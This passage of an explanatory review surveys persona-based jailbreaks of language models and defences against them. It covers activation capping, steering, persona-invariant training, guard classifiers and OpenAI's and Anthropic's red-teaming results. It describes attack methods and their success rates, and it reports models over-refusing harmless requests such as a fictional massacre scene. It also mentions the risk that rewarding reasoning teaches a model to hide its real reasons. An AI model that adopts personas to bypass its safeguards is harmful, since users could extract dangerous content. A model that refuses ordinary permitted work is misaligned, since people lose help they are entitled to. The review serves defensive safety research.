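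The axis may also fit some languages less well. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a similar direction in several groups of languages and compared it with the English Assistant Axis. The cosine similarity was 0.725 for the high-resource group, whose languages have plentiful training text, and 0.604 for the low-resource group. Noisier measurement may explain part of this gap, since the low-resource direction matched the axis from its own language no better, at 0.596. Either way, a developer can't assume that a minimum set on English replies will work equally well in other languages.

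Capping also requires access to the model's activations. A company can cap its own models, but an outside researcher with only black-box access can't apply the cap or check that it is on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the cap out. The three models in the study were not among the strongest at the time, and they did not reason step by step before answering. Lu and colleagues say the method still needs testing on leading models and reasoning models, and that running it in a product, or getting the same stability through training, remains an open problem.

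### When training changes the character

Capping keeps a model close to its default character on the assumption that this default is safe, but further training can change the default. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish a persona, which a model displays in a given conversation, from character, a lasting disposition it has learned. They propose that character is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many visible features of the model's behaviour.

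They took Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, both already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on replies that showed one of three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing with everything) or hallucination (confidently making things up). The replies answered questions on everyday subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then gave the models 100 malicious requests inside persona prompts that matched the trait, and gave the original models the same prompts. The table gives the attack success rates.

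| Trait | Llama, original | Llama, after training | Qwen, original | Qwen, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The persona prompts were almost useless against the original models, so the change must come from the extra training. Testing an open-weight model before adapting it therefore reveals little about how the adapted version will respond to the same prompts. Training in the evil trait hardly changed general knowledge, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't reveal the problem.

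It is less clear that character is the cause. Any extra training can weaken refusals, and this comparison has no version trained for just as long on ordinary replies. A related experiment partly addresses this objection. Su and colleagues trained other copies to show the trait only when a certain cue was present. Without the cue, these copies still refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. But half of their training examples were ordinary, harmless replies, which may have helped preserve the refusals.

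The results for the hallucinating trait raise a different doubt. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, counted a reply as successful only if it gave usable instructions or code. A model trained to confidently invent facts could write instructions that look usable but are wrong, and a judge that doesn't check facts could easily accept them.

Su and colleagues also found a direction for the evil trait inside the Qwen model. Successful persona jailbreaks had much higher projections onto it than direct malicious requests that the model had refused. Their account predicts this, but a reply full of malicious advice would probably project further onto such a direction than a refusal, whatever had caused the reply. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. To test the cause, they would have to suppress the direction and see whether the jailbreaks stopped working. Capping provided a similar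 test for the Assistant Axis.

### Prompted and steered personas

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether steering a model's activations toward a personality has the same effect as describing that personality in a prompt. It compares the two methods using 25 personality profiles based on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

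They gave each profile to four open-weight models in three ways: a short description in the system message, the same description with five harmless sample dialogues, and steering with directions for the traits, without a description. The models then answered harmful requests from about 380 test prompts, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the profiles.

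| Model | Description | Description and dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Llama would have looked like the safest of the four models in a test that used only prompts, and by far the most dangerous in one that used only steering. The ranking of described personalities by risk was fairly similar across the models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Careless, manipulative or callous characters did badly on all four, as most people would expect, but the rankings didn't predict the effects of steering.

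The most surprising case was a personality high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. When a prompt described this personality to Llama, it was among the safest, with a success rate of 3.8%. When the researchers steered Llama towards the same two traits, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any profile. Because they had adjusted the steering to express the personality about as strongly as the prompt did, the difference doesn't simply reflect a more strongly expressed personality. The unsafe replies were also coherent and on topic.

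Li and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. In Llama's activations, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the direction associated with refusing, so steering towards conscientiousness also pushes the model away from refusal. This explanation works for single traits on Llama, but it didn't fully account for combinations of traits on Qwen3.5-9B.

This complicates the use of the Assistant Axis. When Lu and colleagues mapped 240 traits in the same way as the roles, "conscientious" came out at the Assistant-like end of the main trait direction in all three of their models, so one might have expected steering towards it to make a model safer. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and a single trait's direction differs from the whole axis. But a direction's label doesn't guarantee how steering along it will affect refusals. The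 evidence that the Assistant Axis makes models safer comes from measuring harmful replies under steering, and a developer would have to repeat that measurement on each new model.

The comparison also shows that steering can reveal only a limited amount about ordinary persona jailbreaks. A steered model is not in the same internal state as one prompted with a description of the character, even if their replies sound alike. At the layers that seem to matter most for safety, the two kinds of prompt produced similar activations, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.92, but the similarity between prompted and steered activations was only 0.11 to 0.20.

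Step-by-step reasoning gave only partial protection. Li and colleagues tested two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ, and persona prompts succeeded 17.9% and 15.2% of the time, respectively. With stronger steering than in the main test, the conscientious and agreeable profile reached 60% on the DeepSeek model. A neutral profile reached 28.8% under the same conditions, so roughly half of the effect came from the steering itself. QwQ was much more resistant, averaging 9.3%. Its written reasoning contained more returns to safety rules and more self-corrections, which may explain the difference, but the researchers identified these patterns with a rough automatic method and offer the explanation only as a hypothesis.

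Ordinary users can't steer a commercial model through a chat window, so the high rates under steering matter for open-weight models and for developers who use steering to give a product a particular personality. Such a developer could steer an assistant to be more conscientious and agreeable, run the usual prompt tests only on the original model, and not notice that steering had made the assistant less safe.

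## Training models to judge the request and not the role

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reported that automatically evolved persona prompts cut several models' refusal rates by 50% to 70%. Activation capping counters persona jailbreaks while a model is running. Another option is to train the model to make the same safety decision about a request whatever character it is playing.

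Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, developed a method of this kind called Persona-Invariant Alignment. (This is a different Li from the lead author of *Persona Non Grata*.) Their premise is that a character may change how a model words its reply to a harmful question, but not whether the reply is safe. For any harmful question q and any persona p, they want

P(safe reply | p, q) ≈ P(safe reply | q)

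This covers only questions that are harmful on their own, unlike the tax evader's question about overhead costs in Shah and colleagues' dataset.

### The training objective

The method pits an attacker against a defender. The attacker is a search program that resembles GPTFuzzer, but it varies descriptions of characters instead of jailbreak templates. The defender is the model, which trains on the attacks that worked. Its training minimises the sum of three terms:

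L = L_preference + 0.1 × L_examples + L_consistency

The preference term uses direct preference optimization. Each training example has a harmful question inside a persona prompt, a safe reply, and an unsafe reply that the persona had drawn from the model. For each example, the term is

−ln σ(β(Δ_safe − Δ_unsafe))

Here Δ is how much the logarithm of a reply's probability has risen since training began, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The term shrinks as the safe reply becomes more probable relative to the unsafe one.

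The examples term is ordinary training on good replies to harmless requests, which is meant to keep the model useful.

The consistency term compares the model with itself. The model's predictions for the question without a persona act as the teacher, and its predictions with the persona act as the student. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

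D(teacher ‖ student) = Σ teacher(y) × ln(teacher(y) / student(y))

Suppose there are only two possible replies, a refusal and a harmful answer. Without a persona, the model refuses 98% of the time, but with one it refuses only 20% of the time. The divergence is

0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.80) ≈ 1.48

If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 95%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

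The training holds the teacher fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could make its replies match by answering harmful questions both directly and in character. The consistency term measures only whether the replies match, so if the model answers a harmful question when asked directly, this term trains it to answer in character too. The preference term has to train the model to favor good replies over bad ones.

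Li and colleagues justify the consistency term using the mutual information between persona and reply, which measures how much the choice of persona affects what the model writes. They prove that this can't exceed the average of D(student ‖ teacher) over all personas. But they minimise D(teacher ‖ student), which is a different quantity. In the example above, swapping teacher and student gives 2.63 instead of 1.48. They chose their order so that the model in character would learn the full range of the teacher's safe replies instead of settling on one stock refusal. The proof doesn't strictly cover this order, but the choice is reasonable because both versions reach zero when the persona makes no difference.

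### Results on unfamiliar characters

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on 35,000 examples. Of these, 10,000 were preference pairs built from 100 evolved personas, 10,000 were ordinary safety pairs, and 15,000 were replies to harmless requests. They had another model rewrite a third of the harmless replies in the voices of random characters, so that the trained models wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

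In the main test, the researchers gave each model harmful requests from seven public test sets, using personas of a different type from those in training. They used WildGuard, a trained classifier, to judge the replies. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests from five other sets.

| Version of the model | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
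|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Training on example replies only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Both, without the consistency term | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| All three terms | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

The full method had the lowest attack success rate on both models. The rate was 33.6% on Qwen and 24.0% on Llama with SmoothLLM, and 34.0% and 20.7% with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method that trains a model against attacks it generates itself.

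Ordinary training on persona examples accounts for over 90% of the drop in attack success rate, although Li and colleagues call their new consistency term essential. On Qwen, training without the term lowered the rate by 50 points, and adding the term lowered it by another 4.5. On Llama, the figures were 23 points and 2 points. The term does seem worth having on Qwen, where it nearly halved the remaining successes and also reduced unnecessary refusals. On Llama the gain is small, and two of the seven tests came out slightly worse with the term.

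The models' resistance to new characters is consistent with mismatched generalization, but it does not rule out competing objectives, because the training added thousands of safety examples instead of replacing existing ones.

#### How new were the test personas?

The test personas differ from the training personas in content and in the model they were fitted to. The training personas descended from 35 character descriptions in an existing collection. The test personas descended from the 16 personality types of a popular online questionnaire, and were evolved against a different model, Qwen3-Max, with an older search method.

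The training and test personas differ less in how they were produced. Both search methods used the same instructions for rewriting personas, and Qwen3-Max rewrote those in the training set. The two sets may therefore share patterns of phrasing that the models learned to recognise. Personas written by people, such as those from the 2023 forums, would provide a more independent test.

The unfamiliar test personas were also a fairly weak attack, particularly on Llama. On the same seven test sets, personas that the attacker had evolved against the original Llama succeeded 61% of the time on average, twice the rate of the test personas. For Qwen, the corresponding rates were 75% and 60%. The main test therefore measures how well the trained models resist reused personas that were developed elsewhere. A new search against the finished model would be harder to resist, and the low rates in the table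 don't predict how it would turn out.

The final results are somewhat uncertain because the same judge, WildGuard, scored them, guided the search for training personas, and selected many of the harmful questions. If WildGuard makes consistent errors, the final score would not reveal them.

#### What the training cost

Llama's general ability hardly changed. Its average over five scores went from 60.1% to 60.0%. Qwen's average fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, mostly because of one set of school science questions. The versions without the consistency term lost about as much on those questions, so persona invariance probably wasn't the cause.

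The increase in unnecessary refusals is a clearer drawback. After the full training, Llama refused 17.9% of harmless requests, up from 12.8%, and Qwen refused 9.1%, up from 5.4%.

Role-play scores stayed almost the same on CharacterEval, a Chinese test of how well models play characters in conversation. None of its three average scores, which started at about 3, fell by more than 0.06 on either model. This is reassuring about characters in general, but it is weaker evidence about villains, the characters that models are most likely to play worse after this kind of training, because the scores don't separate villains from other characters.

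### Training on collected jailbreaks

An older approach is to collect many jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. The best-known dataset for this is WildJailbreak (2024), from a project that began with jailbreaks found in real use. Some of its 262,000 synthetic prompts make harmful requests directly, and others disguise them.

A collection like this covers many kinds of disguise, while persona evolution looks for one kind and fits it to a particular model. Nobody in these studies trained the same model on each and compared the results. Li and colleagues did test their persona training on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, where it also lowered the attack success rate, from 45.8% to 24.2% on Qwen and from 12.5% to 2.4% on Llama. On 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, the rate fell from 32.9% to 14.0% on Qwen and from 13.3% to 3.2% on Llama.

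Training against personas thus also helped against other jailbreaks, but Qwen still answered about a quarter of the disguised WildJailbreak requests, far more than it answered in the main persona test. A developer would probably want both kinds of data. The training had a downside here too, since the trained Llama refused 22% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 13%.

More safety data of the same kind may not help much. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of safety examples in the later training of several small models from 0% to 60%, with WildJailbreak as one of two sources. Attack success fell sharply once any safety examples were included, but fell only modestly further beyond a share of 5%.

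### Personas that make a model more careful

If one persona can make a model less likely to refuse, another might make it more likely to. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* by telling Qwen2.5-7B that it was a safety monitor, an expert in spotting dangerous requests. Its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%.

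There were only 79 prompts, so the gain amounts to 14 more refusals, and the tested model judged its own replies. The persona's description also told the model to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, and the same instruction might have worked as well without a character. Telling the model only that it was a safety monitor raised the refusal rate by 8.9 points, or 7 prompts. This is some evidence that the role itself helps, but it rests on very little data.

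The effect also varied by model. In a wider comparison, the same kind of persona raised Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate on these prompts from 19.0% to 29.1%, but left Mistral-7B's unchanged at 68.4%. Two models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues think this extra training had erased the original models' safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen.

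Protective personas also have side effects. Expert personas in general lowered Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and to 66.3% in their longest. The long safety persona was the most protective, so a developer who chose it for that reason might also lose the most accuracy. Hu and colleagues didn't report how often the safety monitor refused harmless requests, which matters at least as much for a product.

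PRISM, which is designed to avoid the loss of accuracy, trains a small add-on to reproduce the replies a model gives under a helpful persona. A switch activates the add-on only when a persona is likely to improve the answer. On Qwen, PRISM kept general knowledge intact and preserved about half of the average gain in refusals, but on Llama it preserved none of that gain.

### Installing a character during pretraining

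Persona-Invariant Alignment and PRISM both adjust a model that already has an assistant persona. Minder and colleagues tried to build a better persona from the start. They followed Marks and colleagues' account, in which the assistant is assembled from characters in the pretraining text. If that account is right, a developer could write the desired character into that text.

They first wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values the assistant should have. A language model then added a short first-person comment to about 10% of the pretraining documents, in the voice of a character who holds those values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. Later training on dialogues taught the model pretrained on this text to speak as this character when it acts as the assistant.

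The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and never for the rest. All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them, and adding comments only near the end worked at least as well as including them throughout. There seems to be little reason to start earlier if the only goal is resisting jailbreaks.

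Early comments mattered more for values. The researchers measured these with multiple-choice questions about the constitution and moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. In the dilemmas, models with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models with late ones. The gap was only about 4 points among smaller models trained on less text.

Another experiment showed that some of these values came from pretraining. The researchers removed from the later training every example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while an ordinary model never did.

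#### Values that outlast refusals

Minder and colleagues then tested the finished models in two ways, by suppressing the internal refusal signal and by changing the conversation format. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every version, and the models with comments lost the most. The models' answers about values worsened much less. Changing the format barely affected these answers, and models with early comments still did better on them than the other models when the refusal signal was suppressed.

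Further training on chemistry lessons had a similar effect. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. Value scores also fell, though the early models stayed ahead. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

Minder and colleagues measured the surviving values by checking which answer option the model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The models rated honesty above deception in dilemmas and still answered harmful requests. This suggests that a preference for good options and a habit of refusing are partly separate, and that ordinary safety training mostly produces the habit. The result doesn't show that deeper values protect against persona jailbreaks.

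The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, and their later training didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. The researchers say they don't know whether the installed character would persist through reinforcement learning.

### What happens to fictional villains

All of these methods try to keep a model safe while it plays a role. Fiction writers need it to play the role well, including when the character is a bad person.

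*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally among four moral levels. Each model received a description of a character and a scene and continued the story. Other language models then deducted points for each place where the reply didn't fit the character.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
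| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. Selfishness seems to be the hard part, and malice adds little further difficulty.

The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. Given a scene in which two manipulative rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best of the models at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Claude's version is worse fiction and isn't obviously safer.

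Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with more and less safety training, and some of their results fit the explanation poorly. Models lost more points on loyalty in good characters (about 3.4) than on cruelty in villains (3.33), although safety training doesn't discourage loyalty. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest villain scores, below the Claude models that Yi and colleagues single out as strongly safety-trained. Deceitful characters may simply be harder to write, since they say one thing and want another. They may also be rarer in training text. Only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the study drew on were villains.

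#### Characters over a hundred exchanges

Most tests of personas use a single message, but a writer may work with a character for hours. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in the WildChat collection. At ten points in each conversation, they tested how the model would respond to dangerous questions and to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

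At the start of the conversations, models playing characters answered more of the dangerous questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the ordinary assistant did. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the dangerous questions, approaching the assistant's rate, but they also sounded less and less like their characters. The improvement in safety therefore seems to come from the models gradually dropping the role, not from their learning to combine it with good judgement.

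The role faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they asked the character about itself. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests keep a model near its assistant persona. But in conversations about the character, the models refused harmless questions more and more often. Larger models stayed in character better, though even the largest lost some of the role.

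One of the harmless questions was how to stage a massacre for a television show. Gemma 3, playing a witch from a historical drama, at first advised focusing on the silence and broken lives in the aftermath. After 102 rounds in the same role, it refused to help, even for a fictional show. The first answer could have helped a scriptwriter and contained nothing useful to a killer.

### A novelist's arsonist

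Suppose a novelist asks a model to play an arsonist who runs a protection racket, in a scene with a shopkeeper who has stopped paying. The arsonist can talk about how quickly old buildings burn, mention the shopkeeper's daughter by name, and leave a box of matches on the counter. The scene should be frightening, and nothing in it would help anyone start a fire.

She then asks him to explain, still in character, how he makes his fires look like accidents. A boast would be fine, but accurate instructions would also work outside the novel. The model would refuse a direct request for them, so the rule behind Persona-Invariant Alignment correctly keeps them out of the arsonist's lines too.

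The same rule could fail on the threats in the novel. Without the novel, a request to frighten a shopkeeper into paying looks like extortion, and a model should probably refuse it. The fiction changes what the user is asking for, so a developer who applied the rule to every request that sounds harmful on its own would train the model to refuse to write the scene. The method therefore depends on first deciding which requests are harmful in any setting, and Li and colleagues left much of that decision to an automatic classifier.

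Asking what someone could do with the reply outside the story may work better. This permits the threats and rules out the instructions. It also rules out a threat written as a letter to a real shopkeeper at a real address, because the novelist could post it and do harm, even though it contains no instructions.

Withholding the method needn't spoil the scene, because a criminal has good reasons not to explain his methods to a victim. He can laugh at the question or answer with another threat. One of Li and colleagues' trained models partly managed this. Playing a rough trickster, it refused to give dangerous instructions and spoke of having seen what happens to people who play with fire, but then suggested building a model rocket or learning to code. The reply was safe, but the suggestions didn't fit the character.

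Existing tests would each miss part of the problem. A test for harm would accept the advice about hobbies, while a test for acting might give full marks to an arsonist who convincingly recites a working method. To find out whether a model can play this character properly, a developer would have to score the same replies for both harm and acting, late in a long conversation as well as at the start.

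## How deployed models are defended and tested in 2026

Commercial chat products in 2026 defend against persona prompts with more than the model's safety training. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with trained refusals, classifiers that screen the conversation, and later investigation of suspicious accounts. The company calls this approach defence in depth in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

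Most of the experiments described so far tested a model without added defenses around it. A low jailbreak success rate today may come from the model, the system around it, or both, so readers can interpret a recent result only if they know which defenses the testers left on.

### Reasoning about the policy before answering

Many leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used this reasoning for safety training in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). Their method teaches a model the text of the safety rules and has it practise applying them, whereas ordinary safety training leaves it to infer the rules from the replies that raters preferred.

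The researchers give a model a request together with the relevant part of the written safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before replying. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the researchers keep those that score well. They then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Next, the model answers new requests, and the scoring model rewards good replies. The scoring model doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach the model to disguise its real reasons.

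Guan and colleagues reported that this training made OpenAI's o1 models more resistant to jailbreaks while also reducing unnecessary refusals. Improving one usually worsens the other, as it did in several of the training experiments in the previous section. The training also carried over to kinds of requests that its examples had not included, as a remedy for mismatched generalization should.

The method suits make-believe prompts in principle. A model asked to play the novelist's arsonist can reason about its policy and work out that the threats are harmless outside the story but the instructions are not. However, the two reasoning models that Li, Yang and colleagues tested still complied with some persona prompts. Neither model came from OpenAI, so the results don't show how well this training works.

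OpenAI still credits reasoning with helping its models resist attempts to bypass their rules. Astra's scores can't show how much reasoning contributes, because OpenAI also trained Astra against automated attackers.

### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier is a separate model that checks the conversation without taking part in the role-play, so a persona prompt has to get past both the chat model and the classifier.

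Anthropic's researchers described the best-known system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a constitution, here a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block, and had a language model generate example conversations of each kind. The model also translated the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results, one for the user's prompt and one for the reply. The reply classifier checks the text as the chat model writes it and can stop the reply partway through.

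Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. On a sample of real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with the classifiers, a difference that could be due to chance. The main drawback was a 23.7% increase in computation.

The 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of prompts that nobody had adapted to the finished system, and the classifiers had been trained on text produced in a similar way.

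Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. The original system checked each reply without the surrounding conversation, so it could miss content that looked harmless on its own. The new classifier reads each reply together with what came before. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a much lighter check screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones.

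The cascade takes about one-fortieth as much compute as running the researchers' full-context classifier, which is not the 2025 system, on every exchange. The cascade refused 0.05% of real traffic. After more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, the researchers reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions without being rewritten for each one.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, which it describes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities and safety tests published at its release. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's list of threats decides whether to block the reply. In higher-risk uses, more classifiers monitor Astra's activations while it writes. If the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the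 reply and runs a separate check on the content before blocking the reply or letting it continue.

Activation classifiers, like the Assistant Axis, use a model's internal activations, but they predict harmful content. In principle, a model can therefore play a ghost or an angel without triggering them.

This cascade covers only two areas of harm. A persona prompt about fraud or harassment would presumably not reach the slower model, so defense in those areas depends more on Astra's own training.

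#### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose a model answers 5% of jailbreak prompts and a classifier misses 5% of harmful replies. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of the prompts succeed. If the classifier misses every harmful reply the model gives, it adds no protection and 5% still succeed.

OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping Astra's biology safety training separate from the training of its classifiers. This is sensible, but both layers still learn from some of the same kinds of material, such as examples based on OpenAI's own threat scenarios. Only testing each layer alone and both together would show how independent they are.

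### Accounts, verified users and bounties

A fuzzer such as GPTFuzzer may fail hundreds of times before it succeeds. A filter that judges each message separately can't detect this run of failed attempts, but a company that tracks the account's activity can.

OpenAI may send such an account for automated or human review. It can then limit the account's access to sensitive abilities, suspend it, or move it to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses more. Businesses that build on the model can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. These measures are weaker against an attacker who opens several accounts or splits a task between them, and OpenAI lists both tactics as threats.

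OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity grants the kind of special permission that users falsely claim in developer-mode prompts. People and organisations verify their identity with the company, and its models then refuse fewer of their requests.

OpenAI tested Astra under Daybreak Blue, one level of this programme. Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real, rose from 2.4% to 92%, but it still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. A model's refusals can therefore depend heavily on who is asking, which is established by the account rather than the prompt. A jailbreak success rate measured on an ordinary account doesn't apply to a verified one.

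Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for remaining failures. Before the final test of its first classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be sold.

Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The same classifiers had looked almost impossible to break when tested on 10,000 fixed prompts. The contrast is a good reason to prefer tests in which people can learn from their failures. But when nobody claims a bounty, it's hard to tell whether the defence is strong or too few skilled people entered.

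### Astra against automated attackers

The jailbreak tests in the Astra card cover the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI used attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write a fixed set of prompts intended to jailbreak its earlier models. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused.

| Area of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
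|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and GPT-6 Luna is a small, cheap model in the same family as Astra. OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval for every figure, which few of the studies in earlier sections did. Judging by the width of the intervals, each row is based on roughly 350 to 400 prompts.

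The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores, and OpenAI warns that these scores don't reflect ordinary use. The scores in Astra's column are inflated because attacks tend to be weaker against models they weren't developed for, as Li, Wen and colleagues found with evolved personas.

To guard against simple memorisation, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. The published figures combine both halves, so the refusal rate for that attacker's prompts alone is unclear. On cybersecurity, where Astra refused 91.5% of prompts overall, that rate could be as low as 83% if Astra refused every prompt in the other half.

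OpenAI also divides the results by type of harm and not by technique, so there is no separate score for persona role-play. It does not name the judge either, and a judge's errors matter most when so few attacks succeed.

OpenAI notes that some of Luna's scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A table of refused attacks can't distinguish this tendency from good judgement.

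The closest thing to a test of developer-mode prompts is OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy test, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted these attacks 99.99% of the time. It calls the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer show improvement.

#### Attackers that adapt

A second test uses attackers that converse with Astra and adapt to its replies. OpenAI counts a success for the model only if it withstands all *n* attempts. This measures the repeated-sampling problem from the defender's side, and it is a harsh standard because a model that withstands 98% of independent attempts withstands 50 in a row only 36% of the time.

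OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in this test. It describes the attackers as quite different from those used in training, so the result is better evidence of general robustness than the results on the fixed prompts.

### Old templates and new ones

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists regression testing, in which the company reruns old jailbreaks to check that they still fail, among the reasons for confidence in Astra. This is useful because people copy old prompts, but as with DAN, a low score on prompts the developer already knows is weak evidence about new ones.

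OpenAI's regression tests found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks it tried, and systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploits on its cybersecurity benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that these tests had missed and that got the model to help develop exploits. It then added defences against them.

One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single A100 chip, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which an ordinary user can't. That access made the search a more demanding test than an outside attack of the same size, but it also makes it hard to estimate how much effort an outsider would need.

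Four private organisations also tested the model and its safeguards, and could see which layer had blocked a request. OpenAI checked first whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden content, then whether it left the model's ability to do the work intact. The second criterion rules out the empty answers that inflated earlier success rates. None of the four found a jailbreak that met both criteria. OpenAI still expects that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

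### When one layer hides another

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is a substantial burden on biologists with ordinary questions.

The 82.9% measures something different from the 97% and 98% in OpenAI's biology tests, which are higher even though those tests left the outer safeguards off. SecureBio chose its own list of requests to refuse, and a company can reasonably draw the line elsewhere. When it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that the replies counted as non-refusals varied a good deal in risk.

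SecureBio's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, show why the layers need separate testing. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. An early variant with the outer classifiers off rarely refused.

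A test of only the finished product would have produced a perfect score and missed that one of its layers was barely working. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that, even without the classifiers, refused every request on the task. The fix was quick and useful, but this result doesn't show how far it extends, because a developer can correct a model's behaviour on a known benchmark without correcting the general weakness.

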